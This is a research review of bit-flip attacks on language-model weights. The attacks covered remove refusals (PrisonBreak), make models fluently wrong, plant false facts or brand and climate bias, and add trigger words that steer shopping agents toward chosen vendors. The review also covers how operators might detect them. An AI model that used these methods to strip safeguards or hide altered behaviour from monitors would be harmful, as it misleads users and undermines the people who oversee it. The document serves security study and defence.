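| Model | Format | No flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 150 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | float16 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| | FP8 | 14.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 57.2% |
| | INT8 | 17.6% | 51.6% | 71.1% | 86.2% |
| | INT4 | 16.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | float16 | 4.4% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 93.1% |
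| | FP8 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| | INT8 | 5.0% | 25.8% | 44.0% | 74.2% |
| | INT4 | 6.3% | 41.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | float16 | 5.7% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| | FP8 | 5.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
| | INT8 | 5.7% | 32.1% | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| | INT4 | 8.2% | 80.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |

The paper's abstract is slightly too favorable to the 8-bit formats. It gives figures below 50% for INT8 after 25 flips and below 65% for FP8 after 150, but the full results include 51.6% for INT8 and 66.7% for FP8.

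INT8 delayed the attack but did not stop it. Zahran and colleagues also recorded how many flips it took for the success rate to reach 70%, according to at least one of their three judges. It took 9 to 13 flips in float16, 7 to 14 in INT4 and 32 to 56 in INT8. In FP8, Phi-4-mini took 147 flips, and the other two models never reached that rate.

The INT8 figures agree reasonably well with the one other test of this kind. Coalson and colleagues reached only 36.5% on the INT8 version of Vicuna 7B v1.3, though they searched a smaller pool of candidate weights than in their main experiment. The model's average accuracy stayed within about three points of the original.

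INT4 and INT8 have nearly the same limit on the size of a flip, so that limit can't explain why INT4 was so much weaker. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) suggests that rounding errors build up from layer to layer and leave a low-precision model easier to disturb. That may be part of the reason, but the experiments by Zahran and colleagues don't support the paper's broader claims that lower precision makes bit-flip attacks easier in general and that a single flip can disable an INT4 model's safeguards. Both 8-bit formats were harder to attack than float16, and one flip never brought any of the twelve versions above 19.5%. INT4 did give way sooner than float16 in Phi-4-mini, reaching 78.0% after ten flips, compared with 37.7% for float16. Rakin and colleagues attacked image classifiers with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights and also found no obvious relation between the number of bits per weight and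 the number of flips needed.

FP8's resistance may partly be due to how its bits are laid out. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight always changes it by 128 steps, while only a few FP8 weights have exponent bits that allow a comparable jump. But when Zahran and colleagues tried a second attack on Llama 3 8B that could change whole weights, it too left the FP8 version at 6.3% after 150 changes. Both attacks use gradients to choose weights, so both would fail if those gradients were misleading, and a different search might do better. In further tests on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, guiding the search with 64 examples instead of the usual 32 generally gave a higher final success rate.

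### Converting a model after the flips

An operator may quantize a model whose float16 weights somebody has already altered. Zahran and colleagues converted versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini that each had 150 flipped bits. Conversion to FP8 or INT8 changed the success rate by less than 3 points. Conversion to INT4 lowered the success rate from 84.9% to 39.6% for Llama and from 86.8% to 62.3% for Phi, still far above the 16.4% and 8.2% for the intact INT4 models.

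The shared scale factor may explain this. Suppose a flip has raised one weight in a channel to 1.5, while its neighbors are around 0.02. The scale must now cover values up to 1.5, which makes one step about 0.012 in INT8 and 0.21 in INT4. INT8 can still represent the neighbors roughly, but INT4 rounds them all to zero. The INT4 channel then no longer behaves as it did when the attacker tested the flips.

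This experiment converts the weights after their bits have been flipped. An attacker can't reproduce the effect by flipping the same positions in a copy that is already quantized, because the bits there have different meanings. Zahran and colleagues expect that doing so would take a different and perhaps larger set of flips.

### Single flips in GGUF files

Yan and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that one flip can be enough in a quantized model. They worked with versions of Qwen and DeepSeek in GGUF, a format that stores weights, a header and other metadata in one file. They report that single flips caused factual errors, reduced ability or harmful output, depending on which bit was flipped.

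Yan and colleagues' scanner scores each bit by how far flipping it shifts the model's output on average and keeps the top 0.01%. It then tests those bits on 100 queries built around words like "leak" and "privilege". A bit counts as vulnerable if the altered model gives at least one answer that a set of classifiers labels malicious, for example because it leaks a key or contains illegal instructions. One answer in 100 is a very low threshold, given that the intact models Zahran and colleagues tested answered between 3.8% and 17.6% of harmful requests. Yan and colleagues don't report how often their own intact models gave malicious answers to the same 100 queries.

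About 1,000 bits remained after this test. Yan and colleagues ranked them and kept the best five for each kind of failure, so the claim about harmful output depends on five bits. It is also unclear how they searched the rest of the model. The published algorithm runs the model with each bit flipped in turn. At the paper's count of 16 bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights has 24 billion bits. Even at a thousandth of a second per bit, testing them all would take about nine months.

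The tests of the chosen bits are even harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues write that each group "underwent 500-bit flip units" but don't explain how this relates to single flips. If they flipped 500 bits at a time, the 91.2% rate of harmful output and the drop in accuracy to 0.052 are not results for one flip. The paper's text also doesn't match its table of results in places. For example, Yan and colleagues write that the output layer was the most likely to cause weakened ability, with a proportion of 0.683, but their table lists that figure for the feed-forward layers.

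The abstract describes their main example of harmful output as a model calling for human extermination in reply to ordinary queries, but the prompt in the appendix is a request to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. The intact model gave a muddled answer about extinction, and the altered model gave the requested explanation. Since the intact model hadn't refused, the example doesn't show that the alteration removed a refusal.

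A single flip may well ruin a quantized model if it hits a scale factor. Yan and colleagues sort their bits by layer and file region, but not by whether they belong to weights or scales. That distinction matters for a 4-bit model, where one flip in a weight changes that weight by at most 8 steps.

### What an operator can infer from the format

The number format is more useful for estimating the risk from accidental bit flips than from attacks. A model with 4-bit weights takes up a little over a quarter of the memory of its 16-bit version, so random faults in the same hardware will hit it about a quarter as often. Most of those faults will also do little, because they land on weights that a bit flip can change by only a limited amount.

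An operator can infer almost nothing about the risk of attack from whether a model uses float16 or bfloat16. With FP8 or INT8, an attacker probably needs more flips, which take more time and give the operator more chances to notice. INT4 shouldn't count as protection. The evidence doesn't support a fixed threshold, such as "safe up to 50 flips", for any format.

These estimates also depend on details that a format's name doesn't specify. "INT4" may mean one scale factor per channel, as in the experiments by Zahran and colleagues, or one for every 32 weights. Smaller groups usually reduce how much a flip can change a weight, because the largest weight in the group tends to be smaller, but they also add more scale factors that an attacker can target. To estimate the risk, an operator needs to know how large the groups are, which format the scale factors use and which parts of the model remain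 in 16 or 32 bits.

The format also affects how many of the memory's weak cells an attacker can use. Coalson and colleagues found ten cells on their graphics card that hammering could flip, but only two lined up with the top exponent bit of a float16 weight. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit in float16, whereas one in four is the top bit of an INT4 weight. A format that requires more flips may therefore give the attacker more places to make them. No published test of refusals in quantized models has yet measured both effects on real hardware.

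## Recognizing changes in conduct other than lost refusals

PrisonBreak targets only refusals. Other researchers have used similar searches to make a model answer wrongly or praise a brand, or to steer a shopping agent to a chosen vendor. For an operator, these attacks differ mainly in how easy they are to notice. Some ruin the output so badly that the first user will complain, while others leave a model that behaves normally until a certain word or topic comes up. The five papers with the most evidence on this measured correctness, opinions and actions, but none reports whether the altered models still refused harmful requests.

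### Failures that show at once

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, from August 2026, describes bit flips that make mixture-of-experts models generate text without stopping. This is hard to miss, because the user sees a reply that never ends and the operator sees replies that hit the length limit and use far more computing time than usual.

A collapsed model is nearly as obvious. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to ruin a model without access to the victim's own weights or data, and without computing gradients. In its example, a hospital keeps its fine-tuned model private, but the model's design is publicly known. The attacker runs a public model of the same design on public text and looks for the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it. Within that layer of the public model, the attacker shortlists large weights that multiply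 large values, tries out bit flips and keeps the most damaging ones. The method needs about half the memory of a gradient search.

Almalky and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and broke them with between 1 and 24 bit flips. In the INT4 version of Llama 2 7B, a single flip cut accuracy on MMLU from 39.5% to 23.5%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14 to 665. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, and Almalky and colleagues treat a model with a perplexity above 100 as unable to write coherently.

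*Invisible Hands* predicts that flipping bits at the same locations will still work after an organization has fine-tuned the model on private data. This is plausible, because PrisonBreak's flips carried over between some closely related models. But the results in *Invisible Hands* come from testing the same public weights on different benchmarks, which is a weaker test than attacking a model with different weights.

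A smaller experiment in the paper comes closer to the steering mentioned in its title. Here the attacker also has the test questions, which offer four options, and selects flips for their effect on option C. Success rose from 25.3% to 100% in Llama 2 7B after two flips, and to about 90% in Llama 3 8B after ten and in Mistral 7B after four. Almalky and colleagues say a targeted attack aims to make the model always choose one option, but they define success as the share of questions with the target option as the correct answer that the model gets wrong. By that definition, a broken model that always chose A would score 100%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with so little knowledge can choose the model's answers. All these results concern correctness, and the paper reports no flips made on real memory.

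### Fluent answers that are wrong

*SilentStriker* describes an attack meant to make a model wrong about nearly everything while still writing readable sentences. It assumes a white-box attacker and a model running on a small device without error-correcting memory. The 2019 attack on image classifiers increased the model's loss on correct answers. Doing the same to a language model would also raise its perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss, and make its text incoherent.

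SilentStriker gets around this by separating the words that carry an answer from those that hold the sentence together. The attacker puts a few simple questions to the intact model and strips prepositions, articles, pronouns and the like from its answers. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, the remaining key words include "Everest", "Nepal" and "Himalayas". The search then looks for flips that minimize

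(Σᵢ Σₜ pᵢ(t))² + PPL

where pᵢ(t) is the probability of key token t at position i of the answer, and PPL is the perplexity. The first term falls as the model becomes less likely to write the key words. The second rises if its sentences stop making sense.

An experiment on the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B shows why the attack needs both terms. Each altered model has 50 flipped bits, and GPT-4o scores fluency from 0 to 100.

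| What the search minimized | GSM8K accuracy | Fluency score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 65.7% | 66.0 | 19.5 |
| Both terms | 7.6% | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| Key words only | 0.0% | 8.5 | 22,000 |
| Perplexity only | 63.1% | 65.2 | 14.1 |

The full attack lowered accuracy to a similar degree in all five models tested, which had 3 to 32 billion weights. After 50 flips in INT8 or 100 in FP4, a four-bit floating-point format, no model scored above 12.6% on any of three tests of math, reading and factual knowledge. Most of the damage to Llama 3.1 8B came within the first 20 flips in INT8 and the first 40 in FP4. The search chose ten flips per round, and choosing 20 or 50 in a single round did not have the same effect, which agrees with the onion effect that Coalson and colleagues found.

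The evidence for fluency is much weaker. GPT-4o scored the text under instructions to be as generous as possible and to ignore whether it was correct or coherent. Even a meaningless text could receive 60 to 80 points if some words or phrases were recognizable, so a score of 63 could describe writing that any reader would find strange. Scores also fell further in other models, for example from 90.4 to 52.2 on factual questions for a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

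The paper's own examples support this. Only the first of these three replies would pass as an ordinary mistake. When asked for the tallest mountain, the altered model names Mauna Kea in Hawaii and begins to give its height, which a user might believe. When asked for the boiling point of water, it replies as if it were the one looking for an answer. When asked about relativity, it gives a vague sentence about some paragraphs being complicated.

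*SilentStriker* compares the fluent but wrong answers its attack causes to hallucinations. A user who sees one wrong answer may well mistake it for an ordinary hallucination. An operator can detect the attack with even a short math test, on which accuracy falls from about 66% to 8%, but not by checking fluency alone. The attack targets correctness, and the paper reports results for altered weights but no hardware attack. The paper also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, whose weights may move in and out of memory too often for an attacker to flip their bits reliably.

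### Chosen answers to chosen questions

A more selective attack changes the answers to a few questions and leaves the rest unchanged. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) wanted the model to name either John Adams or William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States, and Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain. Their attacker also has white-box access.

The search examines a shortlist of flips and gives each a score S:

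S = (L − L′)/L − (A − A′)/A

L and L′ are the model's error on the false answers before and after the flip, and A and A′ are its accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions before and after. The first fraction rewards a flip for making the false answers more likely, and the second penalizes it for lowering accuracy on the unrelated questions.

Suppose one flip cuts the error on the false answers by 40% but halves MMLU accuracy. It scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A second flip cuts the error by only 15% but lowers accuracy only from 70% to 69.3%, so it scores 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14. The search should take the second flip, even though the first cuts the error more. (The paper's text calls for the lowest score, but by its formula the highest is best.) PrisonBreak's search also protected ordinary answers, but it did so by rejecting flips that harmed them too much.

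Guo and colleagues also restrict the search to flips that keep a weight within its layer's existing range of values. When they used an older gradient search without this limit, the first flip caused a run-time error in all three models they tried.

When the search was confined to the last layer, which scores each possible next token, 3 to 14 flips produced both false answers in all three models. Finding one flip took about seven minutes on two graphics cards. The attack still worked when the search excluded the last layer, though in the INT8 version of Qwen3 8B it took 17 flips instead of 4.

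Believable false answers took the fewest bit flips. In Qwen3 8B, one flip replaced George Washington with Harrison, but replacing him with an invented president, "Sakiko", took eight. Producing both false answers took 4 flips with real names and 32 with invented ones, and using invented names did more damage to the model's performance on other tasks. The intact model already gives some probability to the names of other presidents, so the attack only has to make one of them the most likely answer. Readers are also least likely to question these believable errors.

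It is hard to tell how much the attack reduces the models' utility because Guo and colleagues don't report scores from before the attack. *SilentStriker* reports scores for intact versions of the same three models on the same tests. The table shows those scores beside Guo's results for the altered INT8 models. DROP tests reading comprehension, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Flips | DROP, intact → altered | GSM8K, intact → altered | TriviaQA, intact → altered |
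|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 49 → 56 | 66 → 65 | 75 → 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 | 68 → 76 | 76 → 81 | 71 → 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 7 | 65 → 62 | 83 → 65 | 75 → 52 |

Two altered models seem to read better than the intact ones, so the two papers must have used different test setups. Guo and colleagues also switched off the DeepSeek model's reasoning, which may explain some of its loss in math. Even so, all three models score 23 to 39 points lower on TriviaQA, the test closest to the questions under attack. The penalty for side effects didn't include TriviaQA. The attack may have damaged the models' factual knowledge more than the word "targeted" suggests.

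The penalty can also fail completely. When the search could flip bits in any layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it found four flips that produced the false answers but reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero. In the DeepSeek model, the same search kept GSM8K accuracy at 62% with the penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to 4%, and the attack had still not succeeded after 50 flips.

Some of the paper's details need checking. The main table lists one set of results for Qwen3 8B as INT8, while other tables list the same numbers as bfloat16. The paper also reports identical accuracies for two experiments that should differ, one without the penalty and one with another search method.

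Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on an older computer with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and found about 5.5 million bits that it could flip. But they don't separately report the answers or accuracy of a model attacked this way. An 8-billion-weight model in bfloat16 needs about 16 gigabytes, so it wouldn't fit in that computer's memory all at once. Their results, which concern correctness rather than safety training, are best read as simulated until a test of a model attacked on real hardware is available.

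### Why a narrow change is hard to notice

Most people judge a model by a sample of its answers, and a narrow attack leaves nearly every answer unchanged. If one request in 10,000 touches the altered topic, someone who reviews the answers to 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one affected answer (1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The reviewer must then recognize that answer as wrong.

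Benchmarks have the same weakness. One changed answer among MMLU's 14,000 questions moves the score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An attacker can also include the operator's likely test in the penalty, as Guo and colleagues did with MMLU. A good MMLU score after such an attack mainly shows that the search preserved that score.

An operator who regularly sends the model fixed test prompts is more likely to detect a change in conduct if an attacker can't predict the prompts, but will still miss a change confined to a topic that none of the prompts cover.

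### Slanted opinions

An altered opinion may be harder to spot than an altered fact because there is no answer key to check it against. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi and, in a second experiment, to make them express doubt about climate change. They assume the attacker has identified which open model the victim runs and downloaded its weights.

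Yan and colleagues' objective, CogBias, is the sum of five terms. The first rewards the desired opinion, which a separate model measures by scoring sentiment from −1 to 1. The second and third penalize opinions that vary when the prompt is repeated or reworded. The fourth penalizes any difference between the altered and intact models' next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. The last penalizes large total changes to the weights. When Yan and colleagues removed the fourth term, their combined measure of general ability fell to 16% of its value under the full attack.

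An attack counts as successful on a prompt if the sentiment of the attacked model's answer differs from that of the intact model's answer by more than a set amount. Some answers differ this much by chance, so the table includes the rate without an attack.

| Model | Brands, no attack | Brands, after flips | Climate, no attack | Climate, after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.8% | 84.6% | 10.3% | 80.8% |
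| Mistral 7B | 15.4% | 71.8% | 9.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.3% | 62.8% | 9.0% | 59.0% |

The attack on Llama 3.2 3B took 12 flips. Twelve random flips had a success rate of 19.3%, close to the rate without any flips. Fine-tuning on 300 biased examples reached 89.6%, but it trained about 2.3 million parameters.

Yan and colleagues examined side effects closely in only one case, the brand experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, and found them small. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.06%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Sentiment rose by 0.58 for Coca-Cola and fell by 0.61 for Pepsi, but moved by only 0.021 on average for 14 other brands. These results are far better evidence of a narrow change than those in *TFL* because they compare the same model before and after the flips, but they cover only the smallest of the three models.

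The sentiment scores come from automated classifiers, and the search was trying to raise scores of the same kind, so it may have found wording that suits a classifier without much changing the opinion. The brand examples leave little doubt that the answers changed in the intended way. Asked whether Coca-Cola is a good soda, the intact model says that it depends on taste and health concerns, and the altered one calls it "fantastic and delicious". The change is less certain for climate. In one example, the altered model is asked whether climate action will affect the economy, and it mentions higher costs and agricultural losses from climate change, which are usually reasons in favor of action.

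A user would see an ordinary, confident recommendation. To detect the change, an operator would have to collect many answers on the same subject and compare them with those of an intact copy. The paper describes the result as a threat to "value alignment", but it tested neutrality between two brands and the model's stance on a disputed topic. It reports no physical bit flips.

### Agents that choose the wrong product or tool

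An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and can call tools, such as a product search. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* describes Flip-Agent, an attack that makes an agent act differently when a trigger appears. The trigger can be an ordinary word like "sneakers", which the attacker doesn't need to insert because a customer will eventually type it.

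The attacker knows the model's weights and the agent's workflow, and attacks one step of it. The objective rewards the attacker's chosen words when the trigger is present and penalizes any change in the output when the trigger is absent. An extra term strengthens the model's attention to the trigger, which might otherwise get lost in a long text. Another term keeps the rest of the output in its usual format so that the next step can still use it.

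Flip-Agent covers three cases. In the first, the trigger is in the user's request, and the agent recommends a vendor the attacker chose. In the second, the trigger appears later, for example in a list of products returned by a search. In the third, the attack changes which tool the agent calls but not its final answer. For instance, a shopping agent might search a different marketplace and still recommend the same product.

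The tests used six models for each case, all in 8-bit form, with a budget of 50 flips.

| Case | Attacker's choice made when the trigger appears | Final output unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% (no trigger) |
| Trigger in a later step | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% (no trigger) |
| Different tool, same answer | 67.3–100% | 90–98% (with or without trigger) |

The attack works least reliably when the trigger appears in a later step. The input at that step can be more than seven times as long as the user's request, so a single word has less influence. Side effects are also more common. With Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the attacked agent's results differed from the intact agent's even without a trigger. An operator could notice these differences by rerunning old tasks.

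The first and third cases would be much harder to see from the final output. A customer who asks for sneakers and gets a suggestion from a well-known brand has no reason to complain. When only the tool changes, an operator who carefully compares final answers may still find nothing and would have to look at the tool calls. A sudden shift toward one vendor or service is a possible warning sign. Random faults can also disrupt an agent, but they are unlikely to steer it to the same vendor every time.

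The paper doesn't report how often the intact agents already made the attacker's choice, so it's unclear exactly how much the flips raised the success rates. The baseline was probably low for at least AgentLM-13B, because an older attack with the same budget had a 0% success rate on that model in the first case.

The paper's success rates for Flip-Agent without its attention term look like a copying error. They exactly match the rates for an older attack, Flip-S, in all six models, which is very unlikely for two different methods. Until someone explains the match, these figures are poor evidence that the attention term matters.

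The Flip-Agent paper also tests the attack against a defender who can prevent up to 100 of the most important bits from flipping. The attack still succeeded in more than 90% of cases in every model by using other bits. This agrees with what Coalson and colleagues found when they limited PrisonBreak's choice of flips. The paper reports no physical flips, and its tests measure whether an agent carries out the user's task as intended, not whether it refuses a harmful one.

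## Deciding what the results say about safety training

PrisonBreak removed most refusals from models with billions of weights by changing at most 25 of them. This does not show that refusal depends on very few weights, or that safety training produces something more fragile than a model's other abilities, which may be just as easy to disturb. The idea that refusal depends on very few weights is older than PrisonBreak. Earlier in 2024, two groups of researchers found that refusal has a simple form inside some chat models, but a behavior can have a simple form and still depend on a very large number of weights.

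### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Researchers often treat the list as a point in space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, which can be strongly present in one list and absent from another.

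Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that makes chat models refuse. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position between the instruction and the answer. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else.

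To remove that direction, they replaced the residual stream x at every layer and token with

x′ = x − r(r · x)

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. The product r · x measures how strongly the direction is present in x, and the formula subtracts exactly that much of it. If r happened to be just the first number in the list, the formula would set that number to zero and leave the rest alone.

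"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports experiments on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing one direction from the models' internal activations made them answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

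Arditi and colleagues also found a way to edit a model's weights so that no layer could write the refusal direction into the residual stream. This edit is Ortho, one of the attacks that Coalson and colleagues compared with PrisonBreak. A single direction determines the edit, but the edit changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Coalson and colleagues count 2.0 billion changed weights in Llama 2 7B and 23.4 billion in Llama 3 70B. The refusal direction is therefore poor evidence that refusal depends on few weights.

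It may not be the whole mechanism either. After the edit, Llama 2 7B answered 79.9% of the HarmBench requests, but only 22.6% when they followed its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. The edited model could evidently still refuse many requests when other text in its input encouraged refusal.

More recent work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests, and removing a direction left several components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues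 found one direction for recognizing harm and another for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

### Weights that matter mainly for safety

A more direct way to count the weights behind refusal is to set some of them to zero and see what the model can still do. But the model also needs many of these weights to understand requests and write sentences.

Wei, Huang and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every weight twice in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). One score estimated how much setting the weight to zero would impair the model's refusals, and the other estimated how much it would impair ordinary answers. They selected the weights with the highest refusal scores, leaving out any that also scored high for ordinary answers. A weight that mainly helps with grammar would score high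 on both and so be excluded.

In the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, this left about 3% of the weights. Setting them to zero raised attack success from 0 to over 90%, as measured by a keyword judge, and left ordinary ability largely intact. When Wei and colleagues instead froze the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the others, the model still lost its refusals unless the fine-tuning was slight. So even with a good list of safety-critical weights, changes to weights not on the list can also remove refusals.

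In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (October 2026), Karamat and Chamon used a similar method to find a much smaller set in Llama 2 7B. They compared different parts of the model. Each of its 32 blocks has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part collects information from earlier tokens and ends with a matrix called the output projection. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, expanding the token's list of numbers and then shrinking it with a matrix called the down-projection.

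| Where they set weights to zero | Share of all weights | Approximate number | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (intact model) | – | – | not reported | 52.2% |
| Everywhere | 2.95% | 200 million | 91% | 47.1% |
| Feed-forward parts | 1.87% | 130 million | 86% | 49.7% |
| Down- and output projections | 0.23% | 16 million | 58% | 51.3% |
| Down-projections | 0.19% | 13 million | 53% | 51.6% |
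| Output projections | 0.04% | 3 million | 20% | 52.0% |

The paper's main result is that removing 0.19% of the weights made the model answer about half of the harmful requests while barely reducing its accuracy. But that is 13 million weights, roughly 500,000 times as many as PrisonBreak changed. Karamat and Chamon, who flipped no bits, make the same point and describe their work as a step before a study of bit flips.

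The 53% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from one model's responses to 100 requests, scored by a keyword judge. Karamat and Chamon acknowledge that they have not yet compared their chosen weights with random ones or with the largest ones. That comparison would show how much of the effect comes from choosing weights for their role in safety. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain why it stopped refusing, because its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

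Overriding refusal takes millions of zeroed weights but only 25 bit flips because a flip can disturb the model much more than a zero can. Setting a weight to zero removes only what that weight contributed, which is usually very little. Flipping a high exponent bit multiplies the weight by 256 or 65,536, which adds a new signal, so the flip doesn't have to hit a weight that refusal depends on. Most of PrisonBreak's flips probably didn't hit the weights that these pruning methods would select, because the methods favor large weights and about two thirds of the flips changed weights smaller than about 0.008. The figure of 25 therefore measures how few large disturbances can override refusal, not how many weights produce it.

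### Which bits PrisonBreak chose

PrisonBreak's main search tried only the three highest exponent bits of each weight. To check whether this shortcut was reasonable, Coalson and colleagues scored all 16 bits of the shortlisted weights in Llama 2 7B. The three highest exponent bits made up more than 94% of the 1% of bits that helped the attack most.

In the first round of the attack, 48.0% of the top candidates for flipping were the highest exponent bit. In later rounds, the bit below it was the most common, at 42.4% to 60.4%. Coalson and colleagues suggest that flipping this second bit does less damage to the model's writing. Exponent bits rank highly mostly because of the float16 format, not because of the role of the weights.

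The location of the weights may be more informative. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens are relevant, and the value matrix determines what information the model takes from them. Across the ten models, 28.5% of the chosen flips were in value matrices. An even spread would have put about 14% there, because each block has seven matrices and the search shortlisted the same number of weights from each.

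Coalson and colleagues infer that the attack affects how the model responds to a harmful request more than its ability to recognize one. That is plausible, but the two aren't cleanly separated, because the value matrices also carry information about the request that the model needs to recognize it. Karamat and Chamon's method also singled out the down-projections instead. Zeroing weights and enlarging them may work best in different parts of the model.

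The top candidates were also spread unevenly across Llama 2 7B's blocks. The first ten blocks usually held less than 25% of them, and the middle twelve held between 33.5% and 63.1%. Even shares would have been about 31% and 38%. Early in the attack, the best bits were more often near the end of the model, and later they were more often in the middle. Coalson and colleagues think the first flips make the model produce harmful answers and the later ones improve those answers. This interpretation is based on one model's search, and they report no test of it that confined the attack to one group of blocks.

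### Complying while the refusal direction stays active

If PrisonBreak worked like Ortho, the refusal direction should disappear from the altered model. Coalson and colleagues checked this in Vicuna 13B v1.5 by measuring the cosine similarity between the model's internal values and the refusal direction at the last token of each harmful request. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

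By design, Ortho brought the similarity to zero in every layer. Adding an optimized string of characters to the prompt also lowered it. After PrisonBreak, the similarity remained close to that of the intact model, even though the altered model answered 90.6% of the harmful requests.

Suppose, for example, that the model can begin its answer with either "I", as in "I cannot help with that", or "Sure", and picks whichever scores higher. In the intact model, "I" scores 10 and "Sure" scores 6. An attack that removes the refusal direction might lower "I" to 3, so the model begins with "Sure". Another attack might leave "I" at 10 and raise "Sure" to 14. The model complies in both cases, but only the first attack removes the refusal direction.

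Coalson and colleagues propose that PrisonBreak strengthens whatever makes the model answer. This explanation would fit the search, which rewards agreement followed by harmful content and has no term for the refusal direction. It also fits Zhao's finding that a model can recognize harm without refusing. If the explanation is right, a monitor that only checked whether the refusal direction was still active would miss the attack.

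A two-dimensional map of Qwen2 7B's internal values for 100 ordinary and 100 harmful prompts showed a similar pattern. In the intact model, the two groups were separate. After Ortho, most harmful prompts lay near the ordinary ones, but after PrisonBreak, the harmful prompts still formed a separate group.

These results are weak evidence for a claim about how the attack works. The similarity measurement comes from one model and the map from another. Harmful and ordinary prompts differ in subject, so the separate groups on the map may show only that the model can still tell the subjects apart. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the values, and measuring at the end of the request misses what happens after the model starts answering.

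The similarity result is equally consistent with the flips having damaged the layers that turn an active refusal direction into a refusal. The direction would then be present but have less effect, even if nothing had strengthened compliance. Adding more of the refusal direction to the altered model would test this explanation. If the model kept answering, the flips had probably weakened the link between the direction and refusal, whereas renewed refusals would mean the link still worked.

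### Whether more safety training means more flips

Coalson and colleagues also claim that models with weaker safety training need fewer flips. The three Vicuna models were trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), while the other seven models were also trained on preferences between answers.

| Training | Flips used |
|---|---|
| Example answers only (Vicuna) | 5, 12, 20 |
| Example answers and preferences (Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3, Qwen2) | 13, 18, 18, 20, 25, 25, 25 |

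The averages, 12.3 and 20.6, differ in the direction described, but the ranges overlap. Vicuna 13B took as many flips as Llama 3 8B and more than three of the other models did. Tulu 3 8B, which had preference training, took only one more than Vicuna 7B v1.5. The three Vicuna models also differ by up to 15 flips, although all had the same type of safety training.

With so few models, the difference could easily be luck. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten counts, and 9 of these picks (7.5%) rank at least as low as Vicuna's. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because models from the same family aren't independent. The Vicuna models may also have needed fewer flips for a reason unrelated to preference training, such as the data their developers used.

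The flip counts are also only a rough measure of resistance, because they don't all mark the same level of success. The attack reached 94.3% success on Vicuna 7B v1.3 after 5 flips, but 80.5% on Qwen2 1.5B after 25. The experiment allowed at most 25 flips, so the three models with that count might have needed more to match the others. The counts also depend on how the attack searches for bits to flip, including the examples that guide the search.

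The closest thing to a controlled test uses Tulu 3, because its developers released the model both before and after preference training. Flips found in the earlier version also removed most refusals from the finished one, so preference training left many of the same weak points in place. But this experiment tests only whether flips carry over. Testing whether preference training makes a model harder to attack would require searching both versions separately and counting the flips each needs to reach the same success rate.

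### One flip that destroys everything

The main objection to treating PrisonBreak as a discovery about safety is that carefully chosen flips can ruin any ability. The attack in *SBFA*, a paper from September 2025, needed one flip to reduce a model's accuracy to zero. It multiplies the size of each weight's gradient by the largest change a single flip could make to that weight, then tests the 100 flips with the highest products. Like Guo's search, it keeps each weight within its layer's existing range, so no weight becomes enormous.

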